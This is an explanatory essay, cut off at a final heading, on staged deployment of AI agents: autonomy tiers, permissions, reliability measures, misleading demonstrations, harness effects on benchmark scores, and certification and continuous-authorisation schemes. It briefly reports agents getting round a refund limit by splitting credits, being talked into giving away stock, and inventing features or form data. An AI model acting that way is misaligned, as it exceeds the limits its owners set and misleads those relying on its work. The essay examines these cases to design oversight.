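# Staged deployment of AI agents and the evaluation of individual systems before full autonomy

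## What changes when an AI agent is given more autonomy?

In staged deployment, an organisation first lets an AI agent make suggestions, then lets it act with a person's approval, and later, if the results have been good enough, lets it act alone. Some large deployments stay at the early steps. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review, and the bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, as Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks might describe and test their agents. Giving an agent more autonomy saves people's time, but it also removes a person who might have caught a mistake.

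An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools over several steps to reach a goal. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search or an instruction to a payment system. The field has no standard definition of an agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' wordings. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition is awkward for deciding how much independence to allow, because a system that must ask before every step would hardly count as an agent.

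*Capability* is what an agent can do at its best under suitable conditions. *Reliability* covers how consistently it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictable and how severe its failures are. *Autonomy* is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving its actions. Its *permissions* are the tools, data, accounts and kinds of action that its owner allows it to use. People choose an agent's autonomy and permissions, but they have to find out its capability and reliability. Hsu and colleagues define reliability somewhat more broadly, also requiring the agent to stay within its limits. Under their scheme, an agent that breaches a critical safety condition fails even if its average results are excellent.

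### A refund agent in five stages

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent that looks up accounts, diagnoses problems, issues refunds and credits, and updates customer records through connections to the customer database and the billing system. The shop could enable all of these functions at once, but suppose it deploys the agent in stages. Each stage is a defined combination of permissions and human review under which the agent operates for a time.

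The shop's complaints agent begins in shadow mode. It receives real complaints and records what it would do, but its decisions aren't carried out, so its mistakes don't affect customers. Clerks settle the same complaints without seeing the agent's answers, and the shop then compares the two sets. This comparison can't show how the agent would handle a reply to its own message, because customers reply only to what the clerk wrote.

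In the next stage, the agent drafts a decision and a letter for each complaint, and the clerk corrects any mistakes and pays the refund. The share of drafts that clerks change or reject, called the correction rate, is the shop's first running measure of the agent's work.

At the third stage the agent acts with approval. It fills in the refund in the billing system, and the software pays once a clerk presses a button. The clerk has as much authority as before, but can now approve a refund without looking at the order. In Hsu and colleagues' five tiers of autonomy, an agent whose every material action needs approval belongs one tier below an agent that handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. They use the approval logs to decide which tier applies, checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals that the organisation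 has planted. If reviewers accept by reflex, the deployment counts as the higher tier, whatever its settings are.

The biggest change comes with sampled review, when the agent pays refunds itself and clerks read a share of the cases afterwards, perhaps one in twenty. In earlier stages, a person could at least formally stop a mistaken refund before the money went out. Now the shop discovers mistakes only after paying for them, and it directly discovers only those in the sample.

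At full autonomy, no person routinely reviews individual refunds, before or after payment. The shop can still cap refund amounts, watch the daily totals and follow up on complaints.

### What the agent may touch and how closely people review it

The five stages aren't quite a steady progression from less autonomy to more. In shadow mode, nobody directs the agent or approves its answers, so it runs with about as little supervision as it will ever have. That is tolerable because it has no permission to change anything. The move to drafting then increases supervision by adding a human reader to every case.

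*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends in practice on the tools it has. In the paper's example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide that second quantity into five levels of reach:

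1. The agent works only from material that somebody gives it.
2. It also uses safe internal tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It writes to outside systems in ways that are cheap to undo.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

A pending refund that a clerk can cancel belongs at the fourth level, and a paid one at the fifth. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. This seems right, because a clerk's approval does not make the money any easier to get back. Hsu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their list of twelve classes of action, which counts moving funds as irreversible. They write that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire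 transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can considerably raise the reading agent's risk.

A shop whose agent can issue refunds of up to $50 with a clerk's approval can give the agent more autonomy in two ways. It can raise the limit to $500 and keep the approval step, or keep the $50 limit and remove the approval step. Before raising the limit, the shop needs evidence about how the agent handles expensive and unusual cases. Before removing approval, it needs evidence about what the clerks have been catching. If the shop makes both changes in the same week and its losses then rise, it will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

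Permissions are also hard to specify, because an agent may be able to get around a simple dollar limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* gives the example of a support agent whose refunds above a threshold must go to a human. The agent could achieve the same economic result by issuing several smaller credits or by changing what the customer is entitled to. The paper proposes requiring approval for any action that transfers value, whichever tool the agent uses.

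Safin and Balta argue that the two quantities can be separated in theory but constrain each other in practice. When people review less, they correct fewer errors, so the agent's reach has to shrink to what it can handle unaided. Safin and Balta illustrate this with a set of curves, which they describe as a sketch. Their argument is about where error correction comes from, and they do not measure how steep the trade-off is.

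If they are right, full autonomy will seldom mean unrestricted operation. Once nobody checks individual payments, the limits contain the damage. With a cap of $50 per refund and 200 refunds a day, the refund agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day however badly it goes wrong, provided that software enforces both limits and no other tool moves money. In the top tier of Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the agent works without approval inside a boundary, software blocks anything outside it, and the system falls back to a tested safe state when it cannot continue. Their example is card-fraud screening, where a model accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds under pre-set rules. They think a well-built system of this kind may be safer than one that relies on a human who has stopped paying attention.

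Operators can also give an agent more autonomy for some tasks and tools than for others. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, finds that full autonomy is rarely appropriate in deployment. It treats autonomy as a setting of the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory, instructions and control loop. A refund agent, for example, might pay small refunds alone, wait for approval on large ones, and be unable to close accounts.

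### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They define the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI system.

| Level | Role of the user | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Management of the plan; a request or approval before any action |
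| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work | A way to take over, and to hand back, at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, at a high-risk point, or in need of sign-off | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
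| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user reads the logs | An emergency off switch |

The refund agent fits this scale only in part. Drafting resembles collaboration, and payment with approval puts the clerk in the approver's role. Sampled review falls between approver and observer. Shadow mode has no place on the scale, which grades the user's involvement, not the agent's permissions. The fifth level is also stricter than most people's idea of full autonomy, because the observer can stop the agent but cannot correct its course. Safin and Balta adapt the same levels but let the observer intervene. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of a level 5 agent outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

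"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Its example keeps the model, tools, computer, and request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent draws up the plan and asks which literature deserves a closer look. At level 4, it interrupts the user only for things like a password or approval of the report's format, and at level 5 it hands over a finished report. Developers could build all of these agents around the same model, so a more capable agent need not be more autonomous.

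The examples are sketches, however, and they leave open how good the five reports would be. The independence is also lopsided. A developer can always make a capable agent ask permission, whereas a weak agent can work alone only on simple, well-defined tasks, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Capability reappears in the test they propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold of success, and assigns a level from the help it needed. A better model could move up that scale without any change in when its designers make it ask. (They would have outside bodies issue certificates stating an agent's highest permitted level.)

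Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reported that the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, and Anthropic notes that improved capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. Users' growing willingness to leave the agent running may partly explain the increase, though the median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted more often, according to the summary of Anthropic's work in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They seem to have changed the point at which they supervise the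 work.

Scales like this one go back decades. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out ten levels, from full human control to a computer that acts and ignores its operator. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels for road vehicles. SAE assigns levels by the role the design expects of each party, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver. Hsu and colleagues base their tiers partly on SAE's levels but drop this rule. Their approach is more useful for refunds, because approving payments without thinking about them doesn't prevent bad ones.

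### Staged autonomy and staged release

Staged autonomy, which concerns what an agent may do alone, differs from staged release, which concerns who may use a model. The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters (values set during training). OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but, citing the risk of malicious use, published only a much smaller version. The company released a medium-sized version in May 2019, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model in November. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits.

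OpenAI's evidence was about what people might do with the text. Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate the text's credibility, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version. The increase was small enough to make OpenAI more inclined to publish. OpenAI also wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". None of this evidence was about autonomy, because every version of GPT-2 simply continued a passage of text that somebody supplied. The two kinds of staging also differ in how much a developer can undo. OpenAI could not recall a model that strangers had downloaded, whereas the shop can restore the approval button, although it will not recover the refunds already paid.

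A company can choose how widely to release an agent separately from how much autonomy to give it. For instance, it can sell an agent to everyone and make it ask before each action. But a clean record on misuse by the public gives the shop very little evidence about whether its own agent is ready for more autonomy. After a few months of approvals, the shop has a log of what this agent proposed, with this model, these instructions and these limits, and of what the clerks did in response. Somebody then has to decide whether that evidence justifies the next stage.

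## Why does an impressive demonstration tell us so little?

The shop will probably see the refund agent do well in a demonstration before it has any approval logs of its own. The seller plays a recording in which the agent reads an angry complaint, finds the order, works out that half of it arrived broken and refunds the right amount. The recording shows that the agent can do this. But before the shop lets the agent work without the clerk, it needs to know how often the agent gets complaints wrong and how much those mistakes cost, and one good run gives almost no information about either.

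### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent handles a task correctly 30% of the time. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A seller who records ten attempts can therefore nearly always show a successful one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is much better, but its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it will usually make at least one mistake in its first ten cases.

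If the seller can film ten takes and show the best one, a good recording is only weak evidence of which agent the seller has, because both agents would almost certainly produce one. A single live attempt, announced beforehand, on a complaint the shop chose would be more informative, because the 90% agent would be three times as likely to succeed as the 30% one.

Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. It suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the program that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated airline and retail customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed. To estimate the two, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts c successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

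- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten. One of these contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must not affect later ones. If the refund agent pays the customer in its first run, its second run is a different task, so the shop has to reset the test account before each new run.

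The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is large in practice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. The model succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. It failed every attempt on another group of 18 tasks, so consistency alone doesn't show that a system is capable.

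The 35% figure assumes that every case carries the same 10% risk of failure. Suppose instead that the agent always handles nine kinds of complaint correctly and always fails on a tenth, and that all ten kinds are equally common. The chance that ten random customers all get the right answer is still 35%. But if the shop repeats each complaint ten times, pass^10 averages 90% across the ten kinds. This agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can send the tenth kind of complaint to a clerk. It is also easier to make look good in a demonstration, because a seller who knows about the tenth kind can leave it out.

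Neither measure reflects how severe a failure is. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs 507 business tasks 20 times each and compares the final state of the database with the correct one. It counts an incorrect extra change as a failure, which is suitably strict, but it also counts a system error as a failure, so a crashed run and a refund to the wrong person would each count as one failure.

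### What happens off camera

For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept unusually full records of the demonstration. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write its privacy policy and submit it, and Apple approved it ten days later.

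Before the main run, the team spent about eight person-hours setting up the computer and accounts, and did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up. People stepped in five times during the main run, four times because of Apple's rules or infrastructure and once because the agent had lost track of credentials it already had. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues still count the run as a near-complete success, which seems fair. They also found that almost every published exercise of this kind omits something important, such as a record of human interventions or public logs.

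Companies sometimes conceal human help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. He also describes checkout-free shops where people in India watched video of each customer to work out what was in the basket. He gives no sources for these claims. Brooks also points to human help that involves no deceit. People who use a system often correct its results without noticing, as when they skip the useless links in a list of search results. A clerk who tidies up the refund agent's drafts may also be correcting its mistakes without noticing.

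Developers can also leave failed attempts unreported. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that AI-written research papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Sakana AI's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is known. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop received three papers written by its system and scored one above the acceptance threshold.

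### Performance and competence

Even an honest, unrehearsed demonstration leaves viewers to guess how the agent will do on other tasks. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that people guess badly because they reason from their experience of other people. A person who labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" also knows where the baby is and would never mistake a collage of body parts for a baby, but the image-labelling programs of the time produced the same label without that knowledge. Image systems have improved a great deal since, but it is still risky to assume that an agent that does one task well has the related abilities a person would have. For example, an agent may write a sensible letter about a broken vase but miss that the same customer claimed for the same vase last week, which a clerk who wrote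 an equally good letter would probably notice.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows, and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Two systems can perform alike for different reasons. The horse Clever Hans, for example, appeared to do arithmetic but was reading his audience.

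Firestone is mainly concerned with the opposite mistake, concluding from a failure that an ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float unsupported. Likewise, an agent that gets stuck on a website's test for robots may be able to do the rest of the job, so a failed demonstration is also weak evidence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. The shop doesn't have to settle what its agent knows, because it can give the agent the vase complaint twice and observe what it does.

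*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The study collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates at all. But where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

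A better model can do worse in practice because people give it harder work. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic gets no errors. If the same user concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and asks equally often about all three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong. The survey used benchmark questions and 2024 models, so it doesn't show how large this effect is for agents today.

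### Devin in 2024, and later agents

Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer, with a video that it said showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. The developer Carl Brown disputed the company's account. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the task himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

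The research group Answer.AI then used Devin for a month on its own work and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at its first two tasks, which were moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a tool to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect record. Of the next 18 tasks, one succeeded, three were inconclusive and 14 failed. Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and it made up features of the service. The testers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, so it is hard to know what to delegate.

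This was one team's judgement of 20 tasks, several of which used its in-house tools. But Cognition's own figures were similar. At launch, it claimed that Devin resolved 13.86% of the real software issues in a standard benchmark, about three times as many as earlier systems. By that figure, Devin failed on roughly six out of seven. Answer.AI's three successes in 20 are a rate of 15%. The two rates are so close partly by luck, but the benchmark score was a better guide than the video.

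The results of such tests go out of date quickly. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI reported that the agent Devin fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, though a human still had to finish the work.

By 2026 agents could do far more. In a project that Kapoor and colleagues review, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. But once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to break something else, and one user filed a bug report titled "Hello world does not compile". The project shows how much agents can now achieve,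 but a single project can't show how often a similar one would succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Kapoor and colleagues also cite, found that agents' average accuracy has risen much faster than their reliability.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues avoided several of these selection effects by choosing the tasks in advance and reporting every outcome. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when data no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and open access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

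The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but they didn't. Yet the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

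This is close to what Brooks warned about. A human researcher who could do all that engineering would usually have some idea of when an experiment was too small to settle anything, and these agents did not. The results may overstate the agents' ability, since the organisers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. On the other hand, the graders knew the papers were AI-written and had their own preferred answers to the questions, which may have counted against the agents.

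Two rejections don't establish a failure rate any more than two successes would. The collaborators' median forecast gave an agent a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, and an agent with that chance would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The logs are more informative than the scores because the same faults appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

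### When one success is enough

A demonstration is much better evidence when the question is whether an agent can do something dangerous. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the right measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k tries. An agent that breaks into a system on 1% of independent tries has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 tries, provided nobody stops it after the early failures. That success rate is too low for ordinary work, but a bank should still worry about such an agent. A failed demonstration is weak reassurance, because ten tries with the same agent would produce no break-in 90% of the time.

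Kapoor and colleagues value demonstrations mainly as early warnings. Their app was harmless, but it showed that spammers might soon submit apps in bulk, using the same eight hours of preparation for all of them. They told Apple about the risk four weeks before publishing.

The shop can use demonstrations in the same way, by trying to make its agent fail. When Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, people talked it into giving away stock. If a tester can talk the refund agent into paying for an order that never existed, customers can probably do it too, and they may tell each other how. That is reason enough to keep requiring the clerk's approval until somebody fixes the problem, even if the agent gets the next hundred ordinary refunds right.

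## What exactly is being evaluated when an agent can be copied and changed?

Suppose the seller adds a paragraph to the agent's instructions to fix the fault that let testers claim refunds on orders that never existed. The shop has three months of approval logs, all from before the fix. The clerks were reviewing a deployed configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, harness, instructions, memory, tools and permissions that the shop was using. The fix changed that configuration, so the logs don't automatically count in full as evidence about the new one, even though the model is the same.

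### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the scores came from different harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

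The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did far better in the adapter at the lowest setting than in the standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra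 comparison itself and found an even larger gap.

The standard harness is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapter is for measuring how a model performs with the features its developer built for it, so neither of Astra's scores is the true one. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

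The effect may well be smaller for the refund agent, because these games are entirely about learning as you go, which is only a small part of handling a broken vase. But the shop can't assume that a test in the seller's harness applies to the shop's own harness, especially for complaints that run to thirty messages over two weeks.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, calls for a separate authorisation for each workflow, even when they all use the same agent technology. This is because an agent's risk depends on its permissions as well as its model.

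### Twenty copies of one clerk

Once the shop has tested a configuration, it can run twenty copies of it. If each copy handles 50 similar complaints, the shop has 1,000 cases of evidence about one configuration, whereas twenty human clerks handling 50 each would give it only 50 cases of evidence about each clerk. The copies won't give identical answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but they have the same chance of failing on any given kind of complaint. The shop can also correct one copy and replace the other nineteen with it that afternoon, while it would have to retrain its clerks one at a time.

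The drawback is that the copies share their faults. Suppose the shop introduces a new returns rule, and each of twenty human clerks has an independent 5% chance of misreading it. On average one clerk gets it wrong, and the others will probably notice. Now suppose the shop uses twenty copies of the agent instead, and there is a 5% chance that their shared configuration leads them to misread the rule. The average number of misreadings is still one, but most likely no copy gets it wrong, and one time in twenty they all do and the shop makes the same wrong decision on every complaint that day. Asking one copy to check another's work doesn't help much with a fault of this kind.

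Because copies share faults, the shop also needs a cap on their total spending. If it starts twenty copies and the software applies the limit of $10,000 a day to each separately, a customer who finds a trick that works on one can try it on all of them, and the shop could lose $200,000 in a day.

Agents with different jobs can be partial copies of one another. The World Economic Forum's playbook warns that a single weakness in a model can simultaneously affect all of an organisation's agents that run on it, and says the same of shared harness software and shared tools. A refund agent and a fraud checker bought from different sellers may still run on the same model.

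Copies stay alike only as long as nothing changes them separately. If the agent keeps a memory, the copy in one branch may learn that a certain courier crushes parcels and start to believe customers who blame it. The copy in another branch may encounter a fraud ring and start asking everybody for photographs. After six months, a good record at the first branch is much weaker evidence about the second. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists other things an agent may change as it works, including its own prompts, learned skills, rules for routing tasks and code it has written for itself. The shop can keep the memories from diverging by wiping them every night, but it then loses whatever was useful in them. Or it can collect the useful lessons centrally, test one updated copy and send that version to every branch.

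### What a change does to old evidence

Shajari distinguishes whether a test result is valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, from whether it applies to the agent in its current form. A test of version 17 of an agent's harness is still an accurate record of that version after the agent moves to version 18, but it may no longer apply to the agent in use.

This table lists kinds of change by how much evidence stops applying after each, from most to least. The order is a matter of judgement, and a large change of a kind listed near the bottom can matter more than a small change of a kind listed near the top.

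| Change | Earlier evidence it weakens | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Nearly everything about the agent's decisions; tests of limits that separate software enforces still count | The full set of cases, starting in shadow mode |
| New way of handling context in the harness | Nearly as much, above all for long cases | The full set, with extra long cases |
| New tool | Evidence about the worst the agent can do, and some evidence about old tasks, since the agent may now use the new tool for them | Limits across all tools together; a sample of old tasks |
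| Edited instructions | Hard to tell in advance | The cases the edit targets, and a fixed set it should leave alone |
| Grown memory | A little more each week | The fixed set at intervals, with the current memory and with a clean one |
| Changed surroundings | Evidence from conditions that no longer hold | Recent cases, with approval restored in the meantime |
| New kind of user | The overall success rate, but not the results for existing users | A sample of the new users' cases |

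The seller's fix is to edit the instructions so that the agent doubts any order it cannot find. The obvious retest is to submit claims for invented orders again, but the retest should also cover customers who bought without an account, since the agent may now turn them away. If the shop keeps a fixed set of a few hundred old complaints, it can run the agent on them before and after each edit and have a clerk read only the ones where the decision changed. If few decisions changed and the clerk agrees with the new ones, the three months of logs are still mostly useful as evidence about the edited agent.

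A change in who uses an agent can raise its error rate sharply even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a shop's agent decides 98% of private customers' complaints correctly and 80% of those from businesses, and businesses send 5% of all complaints. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. If the shop signs up more business customers and their share of complaints rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 9.2%. The shop could have calculated this beforehand from separate error rates for the two groups, but not from the old average alone.

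If a supplier replaces the model behind a product without changing the product's name, the shop may not know to retest. It should ask for a fixed version in the contract, and still rerun its old test cases at regular intervals. The World Economic Forum's playbook also recommends repeating the original tests on a schedule and adding difficult cases from live work to keep the test set up to date.

### Certificates, continuous authorisation and a written profile

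Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue *autonomy certificates*. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy permitted for an agent with one technical specification in one environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

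Feng and colleagues propose this but do not report issuing any certificates. For the shop, a certificate would have two weaknesses. It would show how much the agent involves its user, not how often it gets refunds right, and somebody would have to decide which updates are minor. The Astra scores suggest that a change in how a harness stores reasoning, which might look minor, can matter as much as a new model. An agent that rewrites its own memory every day would need either daily renewal or a certificate broad enough to cover whatever it might learn.

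Shajari's proposal tries to deal with constant change by having software recalculate what the agent may do. It works roughly like this:

1. The owner sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
2. Each test result carries a description of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version or the state of the market.
3. When a condition changes, the software finds the results that depend on it and sets aside those that no longer apply. A result counts only if it is both valid and applicable.
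4. The remaining results support certain claims about the agent, and the owner's policy turns those claims into permissions, never above the ceiling.
5. If the permissions change, a counter goes up by one. The software refuses any action that it approved under an earlier count and that hasn't yet taken effect, unless the action gets a fresh approval.

The last step deals with a problem that periodic reviews miss. Suppose the agent gets approval for a refund at noon and the payment waits in a queue until two. At one o'clock, the shop discovers a fraud ring and lowers the refund limit. Without a check at the moment of payment, the refund would still go through on the old approval.

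Shajari built a prototype that adjusts a trading agent's permissions, and tested it with a simulated broker. In one test, the agent did not change, but the market moved into a condition that the agent's evaluations hadn't covered. The prototype cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and allowed it only to propose orders, not to trade live. When the market returned to normal, the prototype restored the earlier permissions. Under a second owner's policy, the same evidence reduced the maximum only to $5,000 and live trading continued, so each owner can decide how much risk to accept. The prototype also reduced the agent's permissions when its model changed, but not when a dashboard's colours changed. After one reduction, it blocked an order that it had approved earlier.

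These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that it would detect a change nobody had listed, because a person has to declare in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing dependencies is an open research problem. The prototype also hasn't been tested on agents that learn while they work, which need it most, and the experiments didn't test gradual promotion. For agents that learn, Shajari warns about training a model to reproduce behaviour that a special harness used to produce, and then removing the harness. The agent may score just as well afterwards, but a model that has learned to spend less than $50 could still try to spend more, so it can't replace a billing system that rejects charges over that limit.

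The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is more like a personnel file than a piece of software. It is a single document for one agent in one workflow, with seven sections:

- identity and scope
- operating context
- authority, including the actions that need a checkpoint
- controls, and how the system enforces them
- test evidence, and the thresholds for granting more autonomy
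- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- sign-offs, and the events that require a new authorisation

Teams complete it in stages, and named people have to approve it before the agent goes live. Test evidence must refer to a specific version of the system. After release, a change of scope, context, tools or authority requires a new authorisation, and an incident or a drift in behaviour may require one too. For a new model or an edited prompt, the team first has to judge whether the change affects what the agent may do or what evidence it needs. This gives the team a lot of discretion, and its members will often be the people who want the update.

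The World Economic Forum drew the profile from workshops and interviews and calls it an early contribution towards a standard, so the case for it rests on practitioners' opinions and not on results from a trial. Still, the shop could start using it tomorrow with a word processor, which is more than it could do with the certificates. Shajari's method could later automate parts of it, since the playbook itself hopes that the profile will become a machine-readable file that software enforces. (What the agent should lose, and how quickly, when its evidence fails is a question of demotion rules.)

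### Changes agreed in advance

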